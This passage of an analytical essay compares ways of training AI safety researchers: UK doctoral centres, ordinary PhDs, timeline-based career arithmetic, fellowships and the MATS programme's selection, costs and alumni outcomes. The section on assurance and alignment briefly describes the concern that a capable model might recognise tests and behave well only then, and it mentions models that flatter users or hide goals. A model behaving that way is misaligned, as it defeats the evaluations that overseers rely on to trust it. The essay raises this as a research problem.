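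These questions explain the mix of disciplines. A computer scientist can detect that the new scans differ from the old ones, but a sociologist is better able to find out why doctors have stopped checking. A lawyer can work out who is responsible if a patient dies. The partners also have a practical interest in the answers. NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control, told the university that its systems need approval and continual assessment, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*.

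York's choice should survive changes in technology better than a commitment to symbolic AI. A safety case can cover a neural network, a symbolic program or a language model if engineers can collect enough evidence about it. But it works best when the system has a definite use. Engineers can list most of what a screening system will encounter, whereas a general-purpose language model might be used to write a poem, advise a suicidal teenager or help run a power station.

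### Assurance and alignment

Alignment teams usually start from the model rather than its use. They study how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, why a model flatters its users, or whether it hides its goals. A York student is more likely to ask whether a hospital or an airport has enough evidence to rely on the system. Most SAINTS students will probably finish without the skills to join an interpretability team, and the centre doesn't promise to teach them.

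The two kinds of research do overlap. A safety case depends heavily on the assumption that a system will behave in use as it did in tests. Alignment researchers worry that a sufficiently capable model could recognise when it was being tested and behave well only then. Even a very large number of good test results would then support the safety case much less than engineers believed. Assurance researchers need to understand this possibility, and alignment researchers need someone to work out what evidence would rule it out.

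The AI Security Institute's job advertisement mentioning safety cases suggests some demand for assurance skills. York's assurance researchers have also started to work on the most capable models. The university received £460,000 from the Safeguarded AI programme to study how such models could safely help drive cars, initially in simulation. If SAINTS students can join this kind of work, they may be well prepared for a part of the field where few alignment researchers have any training.

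### Would the professors have done this anyway?

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI safety should become a respected academic field. Its author thinks publishing papers would force researchers to solve concrete problems, and that the public relies on academia to distinguish knowledge from quackery. A commenter the author calls Steven agreed that universities should do more good research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most subjects, but he doubted that funding them to do so would work.

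Steven's example was an endowed professorship in AGI safety. He suspected that the university would take the money, let its professors carry on with their existing research, and "shoehorn" the words "AGI safety" into press releases and CVs. He thought donors would do better to support a specific project under a named professor, which they could judge on its merits. Another commenter was more pessimistic and expected the research paradigms academia developed by default to be "probably pretty bad".

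Neither British centre took money for AGI safety, so neither could have broken that promise. But a milder version of the objection clearly applies to both. Their grants might have given a fashionable title to research that the same departments would have done anyway.

There is a fair amount of evidence for this at King's and Imperial. STAI CDT advertises the two universities' existing strengths in logic, automated planning and computational argumentation, and many of its students work on those subjects. Ten of the 33 projects have no obvious connection to safety and would look normal in any large AI department. For entry in 2024, the centre also asked applicants to choose from a list of available projects. Supervisors usually write such lists, so students are likely to continue their supervisors' research.

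Even if the professors only relabelled their existing research, a safety title could influence who applied to work with them and what those people wanted to study. Two students in the first cohort chose value alignment in 2019, when many academics still regarded the subject as fringe. Henriksen wrote in his profile that research into safe and trusted AI was "sorely lacking" and that he hoped to contribute to it through the centre. An ordinary PhD in logic would have been less likely to attract somebody with that aim.

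Steven's objection is also weaker against doctoral centres than against a professorship, because of how UKRI funds them. A donor who endows a chair pays a professor, who can then study almost anything. UKRI pays for students and does not let a centre charge for the time professors spend supervising them. A department that won a grant and kept all its research interests the same would still have to train dozens more people, though some of them would have found another doctoral place anyway, perhaps with the same supervisor.

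York had an even longer history in its subject. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* records a £13.9 million grant, from 2017 to 2028, for York's research on the safety of robots and autonomous systems. Ibrahim Habli was research director of that programme when he became director of SAINTS. In the University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023), he said that safety methods already existed and that "we don't need to reinvent the wheel".

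UKRI awarded York the grant for "Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems", but the university now also calls the centre "Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems" and the degree a "PhD in Safe AI". These broader names are easier to understand, though they could lead applicants to think the centre covers the whole field of AI safety.

Assurance and verification seem to have been safety research long before anyone offered money for AI safety, which counts against the relabelling objection. Engineers who try to stop a driverless car from killing a pedestrian are reducing harm from AI, which is all that Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition requires. It would be odd to exclude them because they started early. They have also had to persuade regulators that real systems are safe enough to use, an experience most alignment researchers lack.

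But that reply only establishes that the research counts as AI safety, and a funder also needs to know what the grant changed. The most promising change at York is that the centre has brought in academics from outside computing. The university describes Phillip Morgan as a specialist in tort and contract law, and Cynthia Iglesias as a health economist who evaluates medical devices. York could have simply relabelled their work too, but if Morgan now supervises a thesis on who should pay when an AI system injures a patient, the field has gained a supervisor without taking one from a non-profit.

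The value of these centres depends on the harm a funder wants to prevent. For a government worried about unsafe cars, hospitals and aircraft, York's centre is a sensible investment, and the King's centre was at least a defensible one. A donor worried mainly about losing control of a highly capable model would have received much less for the money, since only about a quarter of the King's projects come close to that problem. Such a donor could still fund a doctoral centre, but would have to attach conditions to the grant. For example, the centre could reserve places for agreed alignment problems and have researchers from outside the university approve the projects.

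A funder could also ask every supervisor for the titles of the last five theses they supervised and compare them with what their new students write. A good time to try this would be 2028, when York's first cohort should finish.

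## An ordinary PhD with a supervisor who works on safety

A university can train a safety researcher without opening a doctoral centre. It needs only a professor who works on the subject, a student, and a few years' funding for the student. If ordinary PhDs work well enough, universities have much less reason to found dedicated doctoral programmes.

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan defend this route in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. The essay mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the non-profit FAR.AI, who enjoyed his own PhD and thinks people in AI safety undervalue the degree.

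### Why research leads might need a PhD

Gleave's argument is about people who want to become research leads. He counts research leads among the field's main shortages, though the MATS interviews only partly supported this. He thinks people learn to judge research ideas only by working on a variety of projects and finding out which ideas fail.

Learning this way alone is slow. Testing one idea can easily take six months, so someone working without help might get ten results in five years. An experienced researcher can often see at once that an idea is a dead end and explain why. A student who brings a researcher like this one idea a week will get about 250 judgements in the same five years. These judgements are predictions, and some will be wrong, so Gleave advises students to learn from the thinking of many good researchers, including other professors, postdocs and senior students. He thinks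 students who start to disagree with their supervisor's judgement are on their way to becoming research leads.

A good PhD gives a student years of mentoring. Professors in top departments often have more than a decade of research experience, and they want their students to succeed because their own reputations partly depend on it. The student also gets three to five years of fairly secure funding, which is long enough to try two or more ambitious research agendas. Publishing papers forces students to explain their work to machine learning researchers who have no prior interest in safety.

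The alternatives usually provide less of this. Independent researchers have plenty of freedom, but few experienced people will give them an hour every other week, which Gleave regards as the minimum most people need. Engineers at a company learn to run experiments faster than PhD students do, but their managers usually choose the questions. Research assistants in academic labs also mostly carry out other people's ideas, though the job can earn them a strong reference for a PhD application. Safety non-profits often have fixed agendas and fairly junior staff.

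All this is plausible, but it rests largely on one person's observations. Gleave notes that most research leads at companies seem to have PhDs. That could be because the PhD trained them, or because ambitious researchers usually do one. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a forum essay by someone who left a German PhD in technical AI safety, points out that some prominent leads, the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, have no graduate degrees.

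A commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience doubted that doctorates contain much of the relevant training. They estimated that students spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes, which is under 100 hours over five years at 2,000 hours a year. Gleave's minimum of an hour with a mentor every other week comes to only 130 hours over the same period. The commenter and Gleave may disagree more about how much a small amount of training in judgement helps than about how much of it a PhD contains.

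### What an ordinary PhD does not teach

Gleave admits that a standard PhD does very little to teach students to judge whether their research matters for safety. A student may become excellent at predicting whether a new method will make an image classifier more accurate on noisy pictures without ever asking whether that would make anyone safer. He recommends making up for this with safety conferences, internships, and working near other safety researchers.

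Students get more of this practice in departments where other people care about alignment. This is the best argument in Gleave's essay for a dedicated programme, though a department could probably get much of the benefit from two or three interested supervisors and a reading group. He describes a format where one student explains and defends an outside researcher's agenda while the others attack it, so students practise harsh criticism without aiming it at anyone in the room.

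He also doubts that most people in AI safety should do a PhD. Someone who wants to be an excellent research contributor would do better to join a strong engineering team, and a doctorate is of limited use in operations or communications. Even for a future research lead, a job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a PhD in a weak department where nobody works on safety.

The other serious problem is that PhD students are often unhappy. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes months of solitary work without encouragement, arbitrary rejections by reviewers, and losing a project because another group published first. Some professors also hire students for a particular funded project, which removes the freedom that makes the degree attractive.

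When a commenter raised similar worries, Gleave replied that many of these strains come with learning to be a research lead and would exist outside a PhD too. He is probably right about the slow feedback and the failed projects. But low pay and dependence on one supervisor are features of the degree, and other kinds of training could avoid them. Both essays advise applicants to ask a supervisor's current students, before joining, what the supervisor is like.

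### Bad habits, company training and departing supervisors

A sharper objection is that many PhDs make people worse researchers. One commenter told Gleave that doctoral students often learn bad methods of inference, write to sound clever rather than to be understood, and become possessive about ideas, and that some face incentives to commit fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job was better preparation than a PhD under a supervisor who did not do clear and honest research.

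Gleave agreed that such laboratories exist and that students should avoid them, but he rejected the conclusion. A PhD teaches useful habits even under a mediocre supervisor, because students also learn from classes, colleagues and reviewers. One such habit is repeating an experiment with different random seeds. Suppose a new training method appears to reduce a model's rate of deceptive answers from 20% to 15%. Training results depend partly on random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a student should run both the old and the new method several times. If the old method's rate varies between 14% and 24% across runs, the improvement may be luck. Gleave said that safety researchers without a PhD or close mentoring often skip this kind of check.

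He had also seen plenty of students with flawed supervisors become good researchers, though he conceded that much of this might be a selection effect.

Another commenter was willing to bet that AI companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities. OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without PhDs, and one OpenAI researcher with no undergraduate degree described getting regular advice from a manager and colleagues across the company. A sceptic who knew people at Google and DeepMind doubted that companies were a natural place to train researchers from scratch. Even if the commenter is right, Gleave's argument could still hold, because companies might train most research contributors while PhDs produced a large share of the leads.

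His argument deals less well with the departure of supervisors. A commenter who wanted many more safety PhDs complained that the academics willing to supervise them were "evaporating into industry positions". A student whose supervisor leaves in the second year may lose the main benefit of the degree. Such departures also limit how many good PhDs universities can offer, however many students want them. A dedicated programme with several supervisors who could take over a project offers some protection, but it would have to recruit them from the same small group.

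### Computing power and access to models

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that academics cannot do much of the most important research because they lack computing power and access to the best models. They may be able to query a company's model, but they normally cannot inspect its internal values or retrain it freely, and they have no access to unreleased models. Company researchers also hear about new safety problems first, while academics may spend years on a problem that no longer matters to anyone building these systems.

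How much a shortage of computing power matters depends on the project. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes, and a single good graphics card can run it. If the developer has published the model's weights, a student can study everything inside it. Much interpretability research is possible on models of this size. Students can also build benchmarks, attack models to find weaknesses, or work on theory without training anything large. When a reader asked how serious the shortage was, the forum essay's writer called it a medium-sized problem and said universities could afford to run the largest models or fine-tune them a little.

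The harder problem is showing that a result holds for frontier models. A student might find a training method that stops a small model from flattering its users, but a much more capable model might respond to the same training by flattering them more subtly. To find out, the student needs someone with a larger budget to test the method. The essay's writer also regularly dropped ideas because they seemed to need too much computing power, and published papers don't show how much research universities lose this way.

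A dedicated degree would not by itself give students more computing time or deeper access to companies' models. A university could instead buy shared computing time for all its safety students, or negotiate with companies for that access. Either would help students on ordinary PhDs as much as those on a dedicated degree.

### How much academic research already helps

Some people think that universities already do a great deal of safety research under other names. A rough calculation from 2020 tried to estimate how much. It began with between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and multiplied by the share of their work that might help to control far more capable systems:

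share = (c × o + s) × t

Here *c* is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, *o* is the share of that research that also makes current systems safer, and *s* is the share of AI research aimed directly at the safety of current systems. The fraction of this safety work that would carry over to much more advanced systems is *t*. Nobody knows these values, but if *c* is 80%, *o* is 5%, *s* is 2% and *t* is 10%, the share of AI research that would help make much more advanced systems safer is 0.6%, or 540 people out of 90,000.

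The calculation also assumed that this adjacent work was worth 80% less per unit than research aimed at alignment, so the 540 academics would contribute as much as 108 alignment researchers. That would have been a lot in 2020, when fewer than 100 people had posted on the field's main research forum since late 2018, and only 37 of them were known to work on alignment full time.

Critics thought the discount was far too small. One argued that people working on other problems will rarely make progress on the core difficulties of alignment. Another said that working without the right problem in mind might reduce useful output by anywhere from 10% to 98%. At 98%, the same 540 academics would count as about 11 alignment researchers. Because the result depends almost entirely on a guess about this reduction, it is decent evidence only that academic work could matter.

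The value of a PhD also depends on how well research skills transfer between subjects, which is disputed. The 2020 calculation left out one possible advantage of universities, their many senior researchers who can guide juniors. A critic replied that most supervisors of academic safety students had little useful to say about long-term alignment. If research skills transfer easily, a student can learn them from an excellent professor of ordinary machine learning and find advice on alignment elsewhere, but if they transfer badly, only a few supervisors are worth having. Gleave clearly thinks they transfer fairly well, since he is happy for students to spend their first year or so on projects unrelated to safety.

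### Starting in 2027 and finishing in 2032

A student who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. Gleave thought that becoming a research lead typically takes about five years, which makes that path unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years. If transformative AI is ten years away, the student would have about five years left to use the skill.

However, people rarely expect AI to arrive on a particular date. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) showed how to work with a range of dates. In early 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 41% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive after January 2029, six years later, and a 9% chance that it already existed. If research becomes worthless once AGI arrives, delaying a career by six years preserves 41/91, or about 45%, of its value.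 The delay would be worthwhile if it made the person's later work a little more than twice as valuable. Lawsen did not trust the forecasts much, and thought a person's suitability for a particular PhD usually mattered more.

Some forecast timelines are now much shorter. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group changed its forecasts only slightly.

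On 5 November, the non-profit METR published a report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that it was progressing roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

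Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

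Older forecasts gave late dates a higher probability. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 20% chance that even an automated coder would not arrive by January 2035. In early 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that artificial general intelligence would not arrive before 2050. Both forecasts predate METR's report, which led Halstead to shorten his, and some evidence suggests that long forecasts tend to be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress and that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated it even more, although errors over such a short period do not show that longer forecasts are off by 20 years.

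A simple model shows what these dates imply. Suppose that human safety research is useful until some transition and worthless afterwards. One graduate takes a safety job in autumn 2027 and does one unit of useful work a year. Another starts a PhD, does *r* units a year for five years, and then does *m* units a year. If the transition comes *n* years after autumn 2027, and *n* is more than five, the PhD is better when:

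m > (n − 5r) ÷ (n − 5)

The table gives the value of *m* at which the two routes are equal. In one column, the student's research is half as useful as the job (*r* = 0.5). In the other, it has nothing to do with safety (*r* = 0).

| Transition in autumn | Years available | Break-even *m*, safety PhD | Break-even *m*, unrelated PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 or earlier | 5 or fewer | None: the job is better | None: the job is better |
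| 2033 | 6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 2034 | 7 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 2037 | 10 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2050 | 23 | 1.14 | 1.28 |

If the transition comes in 2050, a safety PhD only has to make its graduate about 14% more productive. If it comes in 2034, the PhD has to more than double their productivity. That is a lot to expect, though it is possible if the alternative is a career spent running other people's experiments. The table also shows that a PhD unrelated to safety has to raise productivity by considerably more, which is why the choice of supervisor matters so much.

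Very short timelines have little effect on the decision. If a student thinks there is a 50% chance of a transition in autumn 2028 and a 50% chance of one in 2050, the break-even value rises only from 1.14 to 1.17, because the student could do just one year's work before 2028 on either route. A transition around 2032 would weaken the case for the PhD much more, because the student would finish just as the skill became useless.

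This model counts every year's work equally. A commenter on Lawsen's post argued that early work is worth several times more, because the field is growing and later research builds on it. If each year before autumn 2032 counts three times as much as a later one, the break-even value for a transition in 2037 rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Lawsen replied that later work may be more valuable in some ways, because researchers will understand advanced AI better shortly before it arrives, and a field full of juniors may need research leads more than it does now. The shortage of senior staff that employers described to MATS supports the point about research leads.

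The short forecasts also assume that development continues at full speed. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow it. If that happened, safety researchers would have more time and a PhD would look better. But a graduate who shares their forecast might reasonably spend 2027 campaigning for a pause instead of doing research.

Students can apply for a PhD before deciding whether to do one. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024, argues that applying takes little time and money compared with what it makes possible. Many American deadlines fall in December, fees are about $80 an application, and the work takes from a few days to a few weeks. Someone who applies in December 2026 can wait until the following autumn to decide, and by then will have most of another year's evidence about AI progress. They can also leave the PhD later, though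 this may upset the supervisor and make other academics more reluctant to take safety students.

Zvi advises people to distrust any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows or that fails if nothing dramatic happens in 2027. Applying for PhDs while looking for a safety job avoids both problems fairly well. Founding a doctoral centre does not, because the university has to commit money and staff years before anyone graduates. York's first students, for example, will finish about five years after UKRI announced the centre's funding.

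### Paying for the student or paying for the programme

Donors can support this route without creating a degree. The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, supports students who work on preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for research expenses such as travel and computing. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes the research fund as part of the annual support.

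On that reading, the stipend and research fund cost $250,000 over five years. If tuition is $20,000 a year, the total is $350,000, or $70,000 a year. UKRI's contribution to a student at York came to somewhat more than $50,000 a year. The comparison is rough, because the British figure leaves out what partners and the university contribute, and American PhDs are expensive. But it gives no reason to think individual fellowships are cheaper per student than a doctoral centre.

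Foundations can be more flexible than UKRI, which had to fund about 50 students at each centre and accept one theme for eight and a half years. A foundation can support a single student with the best available supervisor in any university, and can stop whenever it likes. The Future of Life Institute, for example, is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders its programme, so a student hoping to start in 2027 cannot use it.

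The Future of Life Institute lists 17 fellows, eight of them from the 2022 class. Three of those eight, at MIT, ETH Zurich and Cambridge, worked together on a 2023 paper about the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another, Zhijing Jin, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where her laboratory publishes on AI safety. This is especially valuable because a new professor can supervise more students. But the institute doesn't report how many fellows finished their degrees or where they all went to work. It also selected people who were likely to succeed. Some would probably have found another way to pay for a PhD, because only applicants who had already started one had to show that they lacked other funding.

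Unusually, the fellowship requires fellows who join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing to give half of their pay, including stock options, to an agreed charity. The institute thinks working for these companies does more harm than good, even on a safety team. The condition should keep more graduates in universities and non-profits, but it probably deters some strong applicants, and it discourages fellows from taking jobs where they could study the most capable models.

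Fellowships also depend on supervisors whom someone else has funded. Six of the 17 fellows are listed at Berkeley, where Open Philanthropy spent more than $5.5 million to help start the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Some of the six might have gone there without the centre, because Berkeley has one of the world's strongest computer science departments. The same money would have paid for about 16 fellowships at $350,000 each, but these would not have added any supervisors until some of the fellows became professors.

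Where good supervisors have room for more students, a donor should usually fund those students rather than a dedicated degree. In a department where nobody works on safety, paying for a new professor would probably achieve more. That professor could supervise ordinary PhDs straight away, and the university could decide later whether it also needed a dedicated programme.

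## The MATS fellowship

MATS tries to do in about a year some of what a PhD does in five. It pairs fellows with experienced safety researchers for 12 weeks, then pays most of them to continue for another 6 to 12 months, but it doesn't award a degree. Kidd, who helps to run MATS, calls it the largest fellowship in AI safety research, and MATS counted 631 alumni by August 2026. A university that opens a dedicated programme will compete with it for many of the same people.

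### How MATS chooses its fellows

The deadline for applying to the MATS programme starting in January 2027 was 6 September 2026. Applicants choose among seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, policy, biosecurity and founding new organisations. They provide their background, two references and some written answers, and take a 20-minute reasoning test. On the empirical track, those who pass this stage take one or two tests of research taste and technical skill. The coding test lasts three to five hours. Applicants then rank the research "streams" they would like to join, each led by one or more mentors. The mentors also rank the applicants, often after interviewing them or setting them a task. MATS uses both sets of rankings to match applicants with streams, and makes offers in November.

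*MATS fellow selection* gives more detail. It is a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026, with no named author or organisation. It draws on five cohorts of application records and mentors' private ratings, and it recommends changes to MATS's next admissions round, so somebody at MATS or working for it probably wrote it. They may have used an AI system, since a technical note mentions saving something to "project memory". Some of the written conclusions contradict the tables, which are better evidence, and none of it should count as an official account.

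One of the analyses, *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, gives the formula that MATS used to score empirical applicants for summer 2026. A language model graded each application, and MATS combined the grades:

score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical grade came from machine learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. MATS multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience matched the streams directly, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant.

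Suppose an alignment researcher and a physicist both earn 8 out of 10 for research and 6 for everything else. The alignment researcher scores 7.0, but the physicist's research grade falls to 4.8, which gives a total of 5.4. MATS says it welcomes people without machine learning experience, but under this formula they needed to be considerably better at something else. About 600 applicants passed this stage.

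### Twelve weeks and an extension

Fellows work mainly in Berkeley or London, usually on their own project, which they define with their mentor in the first few weeks. According to MATS, fellows in past cohorts wrote a research plan and later presented a poster at a symposium. They share an office, meals and housing. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so most mentors can have only one or two fellows.

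Each fellow also has a research manager, who checks on progress, helps with stalled projects, comments on research plans and gives career advice. This saves the mentors some work. According to MATS, the median mentor in the winter 2023–24 cohort estimated that this help was worth $3,000 and let them get 10% more done. Even a modest saving matters because senior researchers in the field have so little time to supervise.

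Fellows can then apply for the extension. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's two pieces of work, and about 75% of fellows continue. Describing MATS as a 12-week programme, as is usual, is therefore rather misleading. If three-quarters of fellows stay for six more months, the average fellow spends about 4.5 months in the extension and less than three in the original programme. A fellow who extends for a full year spends about 15 months at MATS, longer than Oxford's planned master's degree.

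Fellows seem to finish much of their research during the extension. MATS followed the 36 fellows who took a four-month extension in 2024, when the main programme lasted ten weeks. At the end of the ten weeks, most felt that they had only just built up momentum and were far from having publishable results. MATS reports that about 75% went on to publish something, whether a conference paper, a blog post or a codebase. This supports the view of employers who told MATS that three months was often too short to judge a researcher.

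### What a place costs and who pays

In January 2027, fellows will receive $6,400 a month for the main programme and $7,680 a month if they continue, so a fellow who takes the longest extension will receive about $111,000 in stipends. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel, and offers up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects and up to $8,000 a month on others.

Before the 2026 cohorts began, Kidd wrote that each additional fellow cost $40,800. This marginal cost excludes the staff and offices MATS already has. The figure is probably out of date. According to MATS, the summer 2026 stipend and computing budget came to $27,000, which left $13,800 of Kidd's figure for everything else. For January 2027, MATS advertises a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 for computing, a total of $43,200, which already exceeds Kidd's figure. His figure also seems to leave out the extension, since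 six months of stipend alone now costs $46,080.

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, up from $6.2 million the year before. MATS supported two cohorts of 100 fellows that year, so it received around $104,000 per fellow. Donations are not the same as spending, and some of this money probably paid for later cohorts. But the average cost of a fellow, including the extension and permanent staff, could easily be twice Kidd's figure.

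UKRI will spend somewhat more than $200,000 on each doctoral student at York, enough to pay for about five extra MATS places at Kidd's price, or two at $104,000. Two fellows who each get a year of close supervision may well be a better investment than one doctorate for training research contributors, but the doctorate looks better for training research leads, who need to watch several of their own ideas succeed or fail.

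About 96% of MATS's 2025 cash came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Coefficient Giving's money. MATS could therefore shrink quickly if these donors changed their priorities. AI companies give much less. Google donated computing credits worth about $100,000 in 2025, and OpenAI donated access to its products worth $120,000 in 2026. These figures leave out the hours that the companies' researchers spend mentoring fellows, which may be worth more.

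### How many alumni work in the field?

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds these together to report that 78% were working on alignment.

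A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, so about 85 did not reply. If *q* is the share of them who worked on alignment, the share among all alumni was:

true share = (0.46 × 0.78) + (0.54 × *q*)

| Non-respondents working on alignment | All alumni working on alignment |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 63% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 78% |
| All | 90% |

The survey alone is consistent with any figure between 36% and 90%. The extremes are not believable, because they would require all 85 non-respondents to have left the field or all of them to have stayed. People who have left a field are usually less interested in answering questions about it, so the true figure was probably somewhat below 78%.

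The estimate also depends on what counts as working in the field. Independent research might mean a well-funded project with collaborators, or living on savings while applying for jobs. If only jobs and internships count, the possible range is 22% to 76%. One alumnus, who had been applying for safety positions for years, told MATS that working on short-term grants was too stressful.

The follow-up of the 2024 extension suggests that this work can be insecure. MATS heard from 18 of the 36 fellows about five months after they finished. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing a PhD, three had no paid position and only one had joined a technical safety organisation. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of one who had succeeded. The sample is small and five months is a short time, but these fellows had done well enough to win an extension, and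 employers were still not quick to hire them.

Since then, MATS has made broader claims. Kidd wrote that 80% of alumni from before 2025 worked on AI safety. In January 2026, MATS said about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security, without limiting the claim to older cohorts. By August, it had changed the figure to 75% of those who finished before 2026. MATS published these figures without explaining how it calculated them. It said in 2024 that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information, which would largely solve the problem of non-response. But someone would still have to decide whether, for example, an engineer at Anthropic works on safety.

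MATS does not explain the fall to 75% either. People who finished in 2025 had less time to find a job, and they were looking while several other fellowships were also producing graduates.

The analysis of fellows' careers that counted moves between MATS and other programmes provides a partial check from outside MATS. It covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, 218 of them from MATS. Working from people's profiles, the researcher who compiled it found that a similar proportion had stayed in AI safety. He estimated that about 30 of the 647 worked at leading AI companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. He produced these results quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement about who worked in the field, and regarded them only as a rough indication.

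His data also suggest that MATS comes late in people's training. About 15% of its fellows had done another fellowship beforehand, and 7% did one afterwards. At ERA, another of the nine programmes, 10% had done one beforehand and 20% did one afterwards. The dataset includes people who were still in their fellowships, so the shares who did another one afterwards will rise. But other fellowships seem to serve more as preparation for MATS than as a next step after it.

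A survey from the third quarter of 2025 adds little. MATS received 123 replies, perhaps 28% of its alumni at the time, and the unsigned analysis could use 106 of them. Its table implies that 95% of these respondents worked at AI safety organisations, but the commentary underneath gives a figure of 50–80% or more. The table also lists all 18 respondents from one cohort as working at a leading AI company, so at least one of these categories must be much broader than it sounds. The survey may be more useful as a record of what alumni thought they had gained. Of those whose answers the analysis counted, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

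### What would the fellows have done otherwise?

Even if 75% of alumni work in AI safety, many of them might have done so without MATS. MATS asked the summer 2023 fellows what they might have done that summer instead. Half said independent research, 46% studying on their own and 41% working at a technology company, with some choosing more than one answer. So a good number of them were already trying to enter the field. But the question covered only that summer, and someone who spends a summer on independent research may give up afterwards.

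MATS reports that 68% of respondents to the 2024 survey had published alignment research during or after the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. Of those surveyed, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS did not report the two answers separately, so the figure does not show how many respondents chose the stronger answer, "probably". Only 8% said that MATS had made their publication much better, and 10% said that MATS had brought it forward by more than six months.

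In a few cases, the evidence of a counterfactual effect is much stronger. Marius Hobbhahn, who is well placed to know, told MATS that Apollo Research, the non-profit he founded, almost certainly would not exist without the fellowship. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have helped to start organisations or research teams, and one successful organisation could justify the cost of many fellows who would have found safety jobs anyway. But MATS selects ambitious people, so some of these organisations, or similar ones, would presumably exist without it.

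A few alumni thought the fellowship had set them back. A machine learning engineer would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. A doctoral student said that leaving to do unrelated research had slightly harmed their relationship with their supervisor. Another person left feeling that they did not belong in AI safety, though they wondered whether this was a useful discovery.

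MATS reports that it has become much more selective, accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. If selection explained most of the fellows' later success, the share of alumni working in the field should have risen as MATS became harder to enter. The published share was 78% in 2024 and 75% in 2026. These figures use different methods and cover different cohorts, and competition for jobs may have offset any improvement in the fellows. Still, the figures do not show that either stricter selection or better training has put a larger share of alumni into the field.

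The extension raises the same problem. *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another of the unsigned analyses, reports that in the cohorts from winter 2023–24 to summer 2025, 75% of the fellows who took an extension later had at least one publication, compared with 59% of those who did not. Some of the difference probably comes from the extra months of research. But MATS offers extensions to fellows whose mentors endorse them and whose early work impresses reviewers, and these fellows would have been more likely to publish even without the extension.

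MATS could learn more about its effect on careers by comparing applicants who received offers with those on its waiting list. For summer 2026, it made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on the list. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second were working in AI safety two years later, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. A difference between 80% and 70% could easily be chance in a single cohort, so MATS would need to combine several. It should also compare the waiting list mainly with applicants who narrowly qualified for an offer. This would take little work, because MATS already has everyone's application and contact details.

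### Do academic credentials predict success?

Most fellows already have a degree when they arrive. In the 2024 survey, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD. In summer 2023, 88% of fellows had at least a bachelor's degree, and 20% were partway through a master's or PhD.

Applicants have similar backgrounds. *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 36% of applicants for winter 2026 were at master's level and 28% at doctoral level. The commentary says applicants are becoming less formally qualified, but the table shows the opposite for the four cohorts up to winter 2026. The doctoral share falls to 8% in the summer 2026 cohort, but the categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, so missing data may explain much of the drop.

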